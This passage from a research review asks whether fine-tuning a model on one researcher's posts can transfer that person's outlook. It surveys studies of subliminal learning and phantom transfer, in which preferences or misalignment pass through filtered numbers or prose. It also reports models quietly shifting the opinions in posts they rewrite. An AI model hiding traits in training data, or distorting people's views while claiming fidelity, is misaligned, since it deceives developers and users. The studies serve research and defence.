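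Comparing written descriptions of the values, the obvious method, was nearly useless for predicting which values would change together. The correlation between its predictions and the actual changes was 0.05. Other methods used examples. For each value, the researchers had the model write responses that supported it and responses that opposed it, and recorded the difference in the model's activations. Comparing these differences predicted the changes much better, with a correlation of about 0.45. The highest score possible for a method of this type was 0.89.

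We therefore can't expect to guess the side effects of training on R's posts from a list of R's traits. The phrases "distrusts single benchmarks" and "has contempt for industry labs" have little in common, but a model may represent them similarly. One could check this before training by having the model write answers that show distrust, pessimism, a taste for theory and contempt for industry, then comparing the activations. At a correlation of 0.45, the comparison would help decide which side effects to test for first, but it couldn't replace the tests.

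The same comparison may help predict how firmly a model holds an outlook. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 sets of six values, then inserted a message into the conversation to make it look as if the model had gone against them. Models tended to return to their values more often when their activations for the six were more similar (a correlation of 0.43). A user may therefore find it easier to argue a model out of R's doubts, concern about cost and interest in surprising results if the model represents them as unrelated.

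### When a trait is broad and when it stays local

No formula covers all these cases, since the traits and tests were so different. But a habit seems more likely to become a broad trait if the model learns it thoroughly, most of the training examples show it, and the training uses the model's default setting. The trait also seems more likely to appear when a new question resembles the training data.

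Format is part of that resemblance. Li, Dai and colleagues presented the same harmful content as advice to a user and as code, and the code version caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. R's posts are essays, but a question about fertiliser will probably be a request for advice. Rewriting some of R's judgments as replies to people who want advice might help those judgments carry over to such questions, even if articles remain the better format for facts *about* R.

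A narrow habit is less likely to spread if every training example includes an unusual instruction, if a penalty discourages changes to the model's default responses, or if training changes only the last few layers. Including examples of ordinary behavior in other contexts also helps. These methods are useful for anyone who wants the model to express R's judgments only on request.

None of these settings determines which trait the model learns. Settings that would spread R's distrust to farming would spread pessimism just as well, so the choice of posts matters more. Besides posts in which R accepts a well-supported result, it would help to include some in which R doubts bad news that a pessimist would believe, such as a single benchmark suggesting that a model had become worse.

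## Traits carried by text that never mentions them

Choosing R's posts carefully controls which subjects and judgments a model reads, but a model can also pick up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. If it happens with human writing, even posts in which R judges nothing could teach a model something about R's outlook.

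### Numbers from a model that loves owls

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the basic experiment, which uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the *teacher*, gets a system prompt telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. It then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tune the other copy, the *student*, on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the cat prompt, and then ask it to name its favorite animal.

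In Cloud and colleagues' version with owls, the students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Teachers also passed on preferences through code and mathematical reasoning, and misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment through numbers. But Cloud and colleagues found almost no transfer when the student and teacher came from different model families.

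### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem about models that start from the same weights. Zhang and Chen (2026) restate its core in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and suppose that acquiring the trait moves the teacher to $\theta_0 + \Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how much each output on the training inputs changes when each weight changes. If $\Delta_T$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. When the student takes one small training step to reduce that difference, its weights move by

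$$\delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two movements is

$$\Delta_T \cdot \delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves partly in the teacher's direction unless the teacher's change left these outputs unchanged. This holds whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher took a small step toward a preference for owls, the student takes a smaller step the same way.

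The argument requires that the teacher and student start from the same weights, and that the weight changes are small enough for the linear approximation to hold. It covers only the student's first step, and it guarantees the direction of that step but not a noticeable effect. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a similar guarantee for the student's predictions in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, and note that longer training breaks the symmetry it depends on.

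In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that the teacher's training ignored. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits, where guessing would get about 10%.

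At 78% of the training steps, the change that helped the student match the spare outputs also helped it recognise digits. The overlap was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but it added up over many steps to teach the student to recognise digits. When the researchers removed the overlap from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

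### How a preference could get into numbers

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more concrete explanation for language models. Telling a model that it loves cats has roughly the effect of adding a steering vector to its activations. The vector makes the model talk about cats and also shifts its choice of numbers in ways peculiar to that model. Filtering removes the talk of cats but leaves the shifted choices of numbers. A student model can predict those numbers better by learning the same vector, which also gives it the love of cats.

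When the researchers removed this vector from the teacher's activations but kept the prompt, the student learned almost none of the preference from the numbers. Preferences also did not transfer for animals whose vectors failed to change the original model's preferences, such as raccoons and frogs. Subliminal learning therefore seems to depend on the student already having a usable representation of the trait.

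The link between cats and numbers could still be meaningful. For example, a model that prefers cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) reasoned that random noise in the weights would weaken a meaningful link and strengthen an accidental one. They added noise to a model and used the noisy version as both teacher and student, which made the shift in preference 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that accidental features of the model's weights carry much, though not necessarily all, of the signal.

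Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about the steering vector. In Hadley and Gultepe's experiments, students imitated a steering vector only when the researchers had used one to give the teacher its preference. Students of prompted teachers acquired the preference but showed no such vector.

### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. For both, transfer weakened at higher and lower ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

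The effect also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With a rank-8 LoRA, the student named wolves 97.9% of the time under the same prompt and 0.9% of the time under one that called it Qwen. They also trained students under the usual Qwen prompt, then switched the LoRA on only while the model processed the word "Qwen". This recovered most of the effect, so the preference had become attached to a name in the prompt.

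In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (October 2026) reported transfer without LoRA. They fully fine-tuned the base model Pythia-160M using the simplest standard training method. Blank and colleagues had found that this method didn't work in their models, even with LoRA.

Tang and colleagues then tested whether teacher and student need to be the same model. The Pythia and OLMo families include versions that differ in *initialization* (the random weights before pre-training), the order of the pre-training data, or the data itself. For each pairing of teacher and student, they trained many students with different settings and counted the runs in which the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

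| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise among those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initialization and data | 37% | 2.5 |
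| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can transfer between different models, but usually very weakly. Among Pythia models that differed in both initialization and data order, 5,010 runs beat every control, while chance would rarely produce more than 586. The median rise in those runs was 0.8 points. A typical run would show even less, because that median excludes the four in five runs that failed to beat the controls. The largest rise was 61.1 points, but the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general command of language.

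These findings refute the broad claims that subliminal learning needs a shared start or LoRA. They are consistent with the theorem, in which a shared start is a sufficient condition for a small push, not a necessary one. Nief and colleagues could still be right about the chat models they studied, which are at least 25 times as large as the model Tang and colleagues fully fine-tuned.

### Counting numbers

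Tang and colleagues also tested how much of the signal lies in how often each number appears. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's 10,000 continuations. Then they had the original model write new lists and replaced every number with one drawn at random in proportion to those counts. The resulting lists preserved the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers, but not the order of its numbers or their relation to the prompt.

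Across four traits and three versions of Pythia, these lists produced 40% to 92% as much transfer as the teacher's own lists. In four OLMo models, tested on a preference for elephants, they produced 5% to 36% as much. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. Simple frequencies therefore seem to matter more in some models than in others.

This result makes it more plausible that the word frequencies in R's writing could convey some of R's traits. But the teacher and the student in this test were the same model, and the frequencies may have conveyed a preference for elephants only because the student had the same accidental links between elephants and numbers.

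### Preferences that cross families in prose

Ordinary prose can carry a preference much further than numbers can. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had teacher models answer everyday questions briefly while favoring a subject such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan. They removed answers that referred to the subject or detectably favored it, then trained student models from several families on the rest.

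After training on answers by Gemma 3 12B, Llama-3.1-8B favored Reagan in 74% of its test answers and Catholicism in 40%. Qwen3-14B favored Reagan in 96% and Catholicism in 12%. Control students, trained on answers from a teacher with no such preference, favored neither in any of their answers. Text written for open-ended requests, such as one for a story, passed on a preference better than text written for more constrained requests, perhaps because open-ended requests leave more choices to the writer.

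Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for what remains in such text after filtering. They represented each answer $a$ by an *embedding* $\phi(a)$, a list of numbers that captures roughly what a text is about. From it they subtracted $\bar\phi(q)$, the average embedding of unbiased answers to the same question $q$. They then averaged the difference over the whole dataset $D$:

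$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,a)\in D}\big(\phi(a) - \bar\phi(q)\big)$$

The words closest to $\Phi(D)$ often pointed to the hidden subject. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.83 when the unbiased answers came from the same teacher and 0.46 when they came from other models. The subject leaves only a slight statistical shift across thousands of answers, so someone who reads them one at a time can miss it.

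The tilt varied with the teacher model that wrote the dataset. For a dataset that favored the United Kingdom, the nearest words were "telly", "bloke" and "Mum" when GPT-4.1 wrote it, and "Antiques", "Vintage" and "Pub" when Gemma did. The method also detects a subject but not the attitude toward it. Applied to R's posts, it might show that R is preoccupied with benchmarks but not whether R trusts them.

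A dataset can even carry a trait that its writers did not have. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, selected from existing data instead of generating their own. The data consisted of prompts $x$, each with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives their score for each pair:

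$$w = \log\frac{p(y^+\mid x, s)}{p(y^-\mid x, s)} - \log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p(y^-\mid x)}$$

Here $p$ is a teacher model's probability for an answer, and $s$ is an instruction that gives the model a trait. A high score means the trait would make the teacher favor the already preferred answer more strongly. Training student models on the highest-scoring pairs strengthened the trait, even when the student and teacher were different models. Jürß and Liò describe the transfer between model families as weak.

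Each training pair may be only slightly connected to the trait, but thousands of slight connections in the same direction add up. Lecture notes from an MIT course describe such training as amplifying tendencies the model already had, rather than giving it entirely new information.

### What a human author could pass on

R has no weights, so R and the student can't share a starting point, and the theorem doesn't apply. R's writing also can't contain the accidental links between owls and numbers that exist inside one model. These results give us no reason to expect that a student trained on 10,000 lists of random numbers typed by R would start distrusting single benchmarks.

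The results with prose are more relevant, because they didn't require the student and teacher to belong to the same model family. R may write "reported" where others write "showed", or spend three paragraphs on how a test was built and one on the score. Language models learned from human writing which wording goes with which attitudes, so training on text that consistently has these habits might make a student more cautious. R's choice of which results to discuss could have a similar effect, much as Aden-Ali and colleagues produced a trait by selecting data.

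All of that is conjecture. In each of the experiments with prose, a language model wrote or chose the text, and there are reasons to expect a weaker effect from R's writing. Draganov and colleagues gave their teachers one instruction that applied to every answer, and trained their further students on 20,000 examples. R's wording also reflects editors, journals and changing habits, and R may have only a few hundred posts. Even if a model did pick up the tilt in R's wording, it might learn only that R is a cautious writer in general, and not whether R distrusts single benchmarks or companies.

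R's posts also state R's doubts openly, and a model probably learns more from them than from the wording around them. To measure what the wording adds, someone could delete every passage in which R judges evidence, fine-tune a model on the rest, and do the same with another researcher's posts. If only the model trained on R's remaining text produced doubts about the fertiliser trial, that would be good evidence that the text carries a hidden signal.

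The risk is more immediate if another model rewrites R's judgments as advice, or writes many accounts of R for training, because that model, unlike R, has weights, and they may be the same as the student's. Gisler and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals while a system prompt told it to love dolphins. They kept only paraphrases that a second model judged faithful. A student copy trained on these chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than one trained on paraphrases written without the prompt. The difference was 11 points for eagles, and for owls it was too small to distinguish from chance.

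The content of the sentences hardly mattered. When the dolphin-loving model paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. Gisler and colleagues didn't test students from other model families. But a model told to be an enthusiastic assistant while it rewrites R's posts might pass on some enthusiasm along with R's doubts, even if every sentence keeps its meaning. Paraphrases written without a system prompt produced no significant rise in preference for either animal, so it is safer to give the rewriting model no character of its own.

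## What training on one person's writing transfers

The best evidence about R would come from models trained on real people's writing. Researchers have trained or prompted models with text by novelists, bloggers, forum members and AI researchers. Most tested whether the output sounded like the person, which is easier to measure than whether it showed the person's judgment.

### Style

Fine-tuning can teach a model an author's style very well. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had graduates of creative-writing programmes and AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Then 28 readers with training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared one human and one AI passage at a time, without knowing which was which.

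When the models had only instructions and a few samples, the trained readers usually thought the human had imitated the author better. The reported odds ratio implies they chose the AI passage about 29% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors, and that share rose to 74%. Among the other readers, it rose from about half to 80%. An AI-writing detector flagged 97% of the passages written from prompts alone but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models.

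The amount of text hardly mattered within the range they tested. Judging by their training costs, they used about 3 million tokens of training for the typical author and about 1 million for the cheapest. R's few hundred posts might fall below that range.

This study can't tell us much about outlook, because the prompts specified the content of each passage in detail.

Prompting alone works much less well. In *PERSONALBENCH*, Sawant (2026) had Qwen 3 32B write posts in the style of 50 bloggers, each with at least 200 posts available. The model received either five sample posts, a written profile of the blogger's style, or sample posts together with style statistics and posts by other bloggers as examples of what to avoid. As a control, it also wrote posts with no information about the blogger.

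Sawant scored the results with LUAR, a separate model trained to recognise when two texts have the same author. Real posts by the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, and real posts by different bloggers averaged 0.626. The generated posts scored between 0.484 and 0.508 against their target, whichever method Sawant used. The prompts made the model write differently for each blogger, but the results were less like the target's writing than a random other blogger's posts were.

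A language model judge gave a different impression. It listed five style traits for each blogger and checked posts for them. Posts written from a style profile had 54% of the traits, while the bloggers' own posts had 43%. Sawant explains that a language model produced both the profile and the judge's list in the same way, by reading some posts and picking out noticeable features. A model that follows a profile of R could likewise seem to have more of R's traits than R does.

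A prompt that contains the author's own words can also make a control post seem to be the author's. When Sawant's prompts included the first sentence of the blogger's real post, the judge thought half of the control posts could be by the blogger. When the prompts gave a neutral summary of the subject instead, the judge thought so for 22% of them. Test questions for a model of R should therefore not use R's own wording.

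A model can also get a good score by copying. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026), six models imitated 100 Amazon product reviewers, again using only prompts. Most of the models did poorly. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it reused sentences and phrases from the sample reviews far more than human authors repeat themselves. Reviewers with a consistent style were easier to imitate, but a distinctive style made no reliable difference.

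The test of the Dennett model was an early attempt to measure more than style, because participants judged answers to philosophical questions. *The Computerized Philosopher* (2022), a blog post by one of the model's makers, says GPT-3 was trained on millions of words of Dennett's writing. Schwitzgebel and colleagues did not select the model's best answers for their test. Shown Dennett's own answer and four from the model, the 25 experts on his work identified his 51% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

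That was impressive for GPT-3, but the experts could have used style, content or quality to decide. Dennett had also spent decades writing about questions like these, so the model could have fooled the experts by restating his published opinions. All four machine answers came from the fine-tuned model, so the experiment doesn't show how well GPT-3 would have done without fine-tuning.

### Personality

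A personality score is less superficial than style, though still far from an outlook. In *Personality Latents*, Cho and Cheong (2026) learned a vector of 128 numbers for each person from 8 to 64 of that person's posts or passages. A small network turns this vector into a prefix for the prompt, and the language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, doesn't change.

The training favors vectors that make the person's own text more probable. To prevent the network from learning one prefix that suits everybody, the researchers added a penalty:

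$$\max\big(0,\; m + \mathrm{NLL}(x \mid z_i) - \mathrm{NLL}(x \mid z_j)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a text by person $i$, $z_i$ is that person's vector and $z_j$ is someone else's. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is low when the model gives the text a high probability. The penalty is zero only when the model predicts the text better with $z_i$ than with $z_j$, by at least the margin $m$. A similar penalty could help training on R's posts focus on what distinguishes R from other researchers, although learning R's favorite phrases and subjects would also reduce the penalty.

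The researchers tested the model on 360 people who were not in the training data. They gave it each person's vector and asked it interview questions, such as what it does in its first ten minutes at a party where it knows only one person. A separate scorer, trained on real people's writing, then estimated personality from the answers.

The method did best on 120 forum members who had listed their Myers-Briggs type, which sorts people into two groups on each of four scales. It scored 0.782, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a similar test with everyday questions, it scored 0.754 with the right person's vector and 0.499 with a random other person's, so the vectors contained information about individuals. Putting five of the person's posts in the prompt instead scored 0.592.

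These labels are a very weak measure of outlook. People chose their own type to display on the forum, and some of their posts may discuss it. The method did much worse on people whose scores came from personality questionnaires, with 0.588 on one set of people and a correlation of 0.164 on another. We would learn little about R even from a perfect score, since two introverted researchers can disagree completely about benchmarks.

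Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, found that a model's average error can be low even when it fails to capture individuals. They gave GPT-4 and three small open models the Facebook posts of 125 people, typically fewer than 900 words per person, and had the models complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. For openness, GPT-4's estimates were off by an average of 0.50 points on a five-point scale, but two of the small models were off by an average of only 0.47 without seeing any posts.

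GPT-4's error on openness was about 0.2 points for the quarter of people who scored highest and 1.1 for the quarter who scored lowest. It seems to have described nearly everyone as open, which was more accurate for people who were. If R is unusually skeptical, a model that falls back on a typical researcher's judgments would do worst on the judgments that set R apart.

The researchers also gave the models each person's personality scores instead of their posts. GPT-4's answers were then fairly consistent with the scores, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So at least part of its difficulty with the posts was in working out what the person was like. GPT-4 is an old model and 900 words is little text, so a current model with all of R's posts might do much better.

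### Questions the person's data did not cover

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the largest test on new questions. They built a "digital twin" of each person by putting that person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background in GPT-4.1's prompt. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people, on subjects such as algorithmic hiring, luxury goods and misinformation, and compared each person's answers with the twin's on 164 outcomes.

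They measured accuracy as

$$1 - \frac{\lvert \text{twin's answer} - \text{person's answer} \rvert}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's own answers. The table compares the full twins with models given less information.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
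| None (GPT-4.1) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins' accuracy of 75% is only slightly better than the 73% GPT-4.1 gets with no information about the person. The full set of answers did improve the correlation, so the twins were better at ranking people than at predicting their exact answers. Suppose one person rates something 2 and another rates it 4. Twins that answer 3 and 5 are just as far off as twins that both answer 3, but they get the order right. Similarly, a model of R might correctly be more skeptical than a model of R's colleague, even though both models are too trusting.

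The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers GPT-4.1 gave with no information than to those of the people they represented. The researchers describe this as an excessive pull toward the base model. Other models, including Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original survey data, didn't solve the problem, and their best correlation was 0.23.

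The twins also tended to have perfect knowledge where people did not, and to choose the answers a more rational person would give. R's blind spots would be hard to reproduce for the same reason. A model may know why a benchmark is flawed even when R missed the flaw.

These twins learned from survey answers rather than prose. Ten years of posts might reveal more about how R weighs evidence than 500 answers reveal about how someone will react to algorithmic hiring, but the study doesn't test this.

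### Drift toward common opinions

A model can change the opinions a person expresses even when it is working directly from their text. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts based on what people had written about 13 contested subjects. They instructed the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning, then used a set of classifiers to score each original and new version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor).

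When Gemma 3 12B rewrote posts on six subjects to improve them, it moved them on average toward support on every subject except atheism, where it moved them toward opposition. Stronger arguments alone can't explain this, because the samples were balanced between supporters and opponents, and strengthening everyone's arguments would have pushed the two sides in opposite directions. In the main analysis, the researchers counted only rewrites that stayed on the same side as the original, so a writer could easily miss the change.

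Models from different families had largely similar biases, possibly because they were trained on much of the same internet text. The shifts correlated somewhat (0.41) with the models' own stated opinions. Atheism was an exception, since the models' stated opinions of it were favorable but they shifted people's posts against it. A model's stated opinion therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will distort someone else's.

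This is a second reason to be cautious about having a model rewrite R's judgments as advice. The model might soften R's doubts or bring them closer to what it would rate as reasonable, and fine-tuning would then teach the softened version. Comparing the strength of the doubts in a sample of posts before and after rewriting would help catch this.

Models seem to share preferences about research as well. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) tested models on 80 comparisons based on 19 recent machine-learning papers. Each comparison gave a research goal, the results so far and two possible next steps, one of which the paper's authors had recommended. The models' preferences differed from the authors', and several models shared some of these differences. The differences largely remained when the models were asked which step the authors would prefer.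 Training on R's posts would have to overcome those preferences to give a model R's taste in research questions.

### Does an adopted character reach the model's sense of truth?

Sturgeon and colleagues found that models playing historical figures such as Darwin often gave up their characters' false beliefs when challenged. They also tested whether the models represented those beliefs as true.

They used a *truth probe*, a simple classifier that learns to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. If $s$ is the probe's score for a statement, they rescaled it as

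$$\frac{s - \bar s_{\text{false}}}{\bar s_{\text{true}} - \bar s_{\text{false}}}$$

where $\bar s_{\text{false}}$ and $\bar s_{\text{true}}$ are the average scores of known false and true statements. A typical falsehood scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1. The table shows how much training raised the scores of false claims that fitted the character, along with two tests of behavior, all in Llama 3.3 70B.

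| Training | Rise in truth score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different claims, including denials of historical atrocities. In the other two rows, the models learned to speak as the character far more than they came to represent the character's beliefs as true.

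The role did have some internal effect. False claims the character would have believed kept higher truth scores than false claims on the same subjects that the character would have rejected. However, the researchers acknowledge that the probes may partly measure how well a statement fits the context.

The training data is a larger obstacle to applying these results to R. Claude Sonnet 4, rather than Darwin, wrote the 300 training answers for Darwin. The test claims also contradicted facts the model knew well. Most of R's judgments concern open questions, on which a model has less to unlearn, so it might absorb R's outlook more deeply than a belief in the aether. The same kind of probe could test whether a model of R represents "this fertiliser works" as less true after one farm trial than after six.

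### New research topics

*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* comes closest to the question about R. In it, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected papers by 217 AI researchers and grouped each person's papers by topic. They kept the most recent topic for testing and used the earlier ones for training or as examples in the prompt. They then gave a model a problem from one of the later papers and asked it to propose an approach and a detailed solution, as the researcher might have.

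The main experiments used 100 of the researchers, with an average of about 19 papers each. GPT-5-nano compared the proposals with what the researchers had written and scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on five criteria: basic assumptions, strategic preferences, logic, vocabulary, and whether it avoided approaches the researcher had criticised. The table shows the average of the five scores.

| What the model had | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-5.1 |
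|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the researcher | 3.09 | 3.52 | 4.18 |
| Papers by other researchers | 2.88 | 3.36 | 4.10 |
| The researcher's papers on earlier topics | 3.12 | 3.56 | 4.22 |
| The researcher's other papers on the new topic | 3.58 | 4.03 | 4.40 |
| A LoRA for each researcher | 3.16 | 3.55 | not tested |
| One LoRA for all, with a profile of each | 2.98 | 2.87 | not tested |

Training a separate LoRA on each researcher's earlier work raised the scores by only 0.07 and 0.03. Training one LoRA on all the researchers' work lowered the scores, although its proposals shared more words with the real papers. The experimenters suspect that joint training averages out what is particular to each person.

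Gu and colleagues found that the researcher's own earlier papers barely improved the models' proposals compared with no papers. They emphasise that models did better with these papers than with other people's, but most of that difference arose because unrelated papers made the proposals worse. The researcher's other papers on the new topic helped much more, but they may have contained parts of the answer.

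Three doctoral students also read 100 of GPT-5.1's proposals based on earlier papers. They judged that only 2% carried over the researcher's way of thinking and that about half simply imitated the earlier research. A model of R would make this mistake if it generated the question "Did the fertiliser results leak into the training data?"

This is discouraging, but it's a weaker test of fine-tuning than it looks. The annotators extracted about 460 tokens from each paper's introduction. If the LoRAs were trained only on these extracts, each had fewer than 9,000 tokens of training data, compared with the millions in the study of literary authors. Introductions also go through co-authors and reviewers, and they may not explain why the researcher chose one approach over another. R's posts would provide much more text and many more explicit judgments.

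The scoring is also questionable because the judge may have rewarded good proposals whether or not they resembled the researcher's. GPT-5.1 scored 4.18 with no information about the researcher, higher than either small model scored after training on that person's work.

One prompt-based method scored much higher, raising Qwen3's average to 3.97. But its last step rewrote the proposal to match a profile of the researcher on the same five points that the judge scored, which is the circularity Sawant warned about. The judge's separate score for similarity to the real paper rose less, from 3.41 to 3.64 for Qwen3 and from 3.22 to 3.24 for Llama.

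None of these studies trains a model on one person's prose, tests its judgments on new topics, and directly compares them with what a typical expert would say. Gu and colleagues told the model with no papers to act as "a brilliant researcher", so its answers roughly stand in for a typical expert's. But they asked for research plans rather than verdicts on evidence, and they didn't ask the same question about a typical researcher, as Blandfort and Pawar did about AI agents in general. Peng and colleagues did make generic comparisons on new subjects, but their twins represented members of the public and were built from survey answers. Jo found gains across survey topics, but for the population as a whole.

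Asking the researcher for judgments directly may be more efficient. *TIGER* (2026) describes a system that learns a researcher's taste from their ratings and rankings of research ideas rather than from their papers. For each researcher, it trains a separate Qwen3.8-27B model to predict how that person would rate new ideas, then uses the predictions to train a smaller model to propose ideas the person would like. Researchers differed widely in how far they agreed with general-purpose AI judges, which is a reason to train on the individual. R would have to spend time rating ideas, but the ratings could cover cases that R's posts leave out, such as well-supported results that R would accept.

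## The argument from these experiments to a researcher's outlook

Nobody has yet run the experiment that would show whether a model can absorb R's outlook, so the case that it can has to draw on separate results about chatbots, cities and personas. Those results support the conclusion only if five premises are true:

1. R's writing contains evidence of R's outlook.
2. Fine-tuning extracts the pattern behind R's judgments as well as R's vocabulary and subjects.
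3. The pattern attaches to the character that answers the user.
4. It governs that character's answers on topics R never wrote about.
5. It outweighs what the model already expects an expert to say.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who thinks each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, should give the conclusion only about a 33% chance.

### Whether the posts contain the outlook

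In *The Relic Condition*, Deng and Liu (2026) tried to work out how two scholars of cultural heritage reason, using only their published work, which for one of them came to about 1,742 pages. They turned the results into instructions for a language model, without fine-tuning it, and had three senior academics assess the peer reviews, supervision and lectures produced by each scholar's version. The academics found that one version drew careful boundaries between concepts, while the other was better at turning concepts into research designs. When the two versions debated each other, each kept its main arguments regardless of who spoke first.

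However, the academics judged how good the work was, and nobody checked whether the real scholars would have said the same things. Subject matter may also explain part of the difference between the versions, since one had a particular interest in digital infrastructure. Publications also leave things out. For example, R's posts don't mention results R thought too weak to discuss.

The posts don't have to reveal everything about R, though, only enough to distinguish R from other researchers. An easy way to check this is to have a few people read the posts and predict R's verdicts on some later results, then compare their accuracy with that of people who haven't read the posts. If the readers do better, the posts contain evidence that distinguishes R. If they don't, a model might still find a pattern that people miss, but there would be less reason to expect it.

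### Whether training finds the pattern

The best support for this argument is the unknown-city task, in which models inferred a city from scattered distances and then answered questions about its food. R's outlook is harder to learn from R's posts because judgments make up so little of the text. If a post is 1,000 tokens long and only 20 of them depend on whether R doubts the result, a model can get better at predicting the other 980 by learning R's phrases and favorite subjects.

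Similarly, Cho and Cheong found that each personality scale corresponded to a direction in the vectors they learned from people's writing, but these directions were not the main source of variation between people.

However, a model that learns R's phrases can still learn R's judgments. Once it predicts the phrases well, some of its remaining errors are about the judgments, and further training can reduce those errors. This is a reason to expect some learning, but the amount is unknown. To measure it, one could take posts kept out of training, edit each one so that R reaches the opposite verdict in otherwise identical words, and check whether fine-tuning made the model favor the real version.

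### Whether it reaches the character that answers

According to Marks and colleagues, training on a reply makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that reply. A blog post signed by R is instead evidence about R. Even after extensive training on documents about Claude, Kutasov and colleagues' models answered questions about what Claude thinks differently from questions about what "you" think.

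A model can also seem in character without being committed to the character's views. Sturgeon and colleagues asked models fine-tuned as historical figures open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and a judge rated the answers 87 out of 100 for staying in character. The same models stood by their characters' false beliefs only 14% of the time.

The best reply is that context can change what an example is evidence for. Marks and colleagues discuss inoculation prompting, in which the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code. Training on that code then no longer makes the model broadly misaligned, because writing it shows only that the Assistant follows instructions. By the same logic, presenting R's judgments as the Assistant's replies to ordinary requests would make them evidence about the Assistant, though this extrapolates from experiments on bad behavior.

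### Whether it carries over to new topics

Mukherjee and colleagues provide the most systematic support, since they found that a trait's rate outside the training domain rose predictably with its rate inside it. But they define a persona as a pattern that a brief description can capture, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic", and all their training answers displayed the persona, whereas R's rule applies only to some results and the model has to identify which ones.

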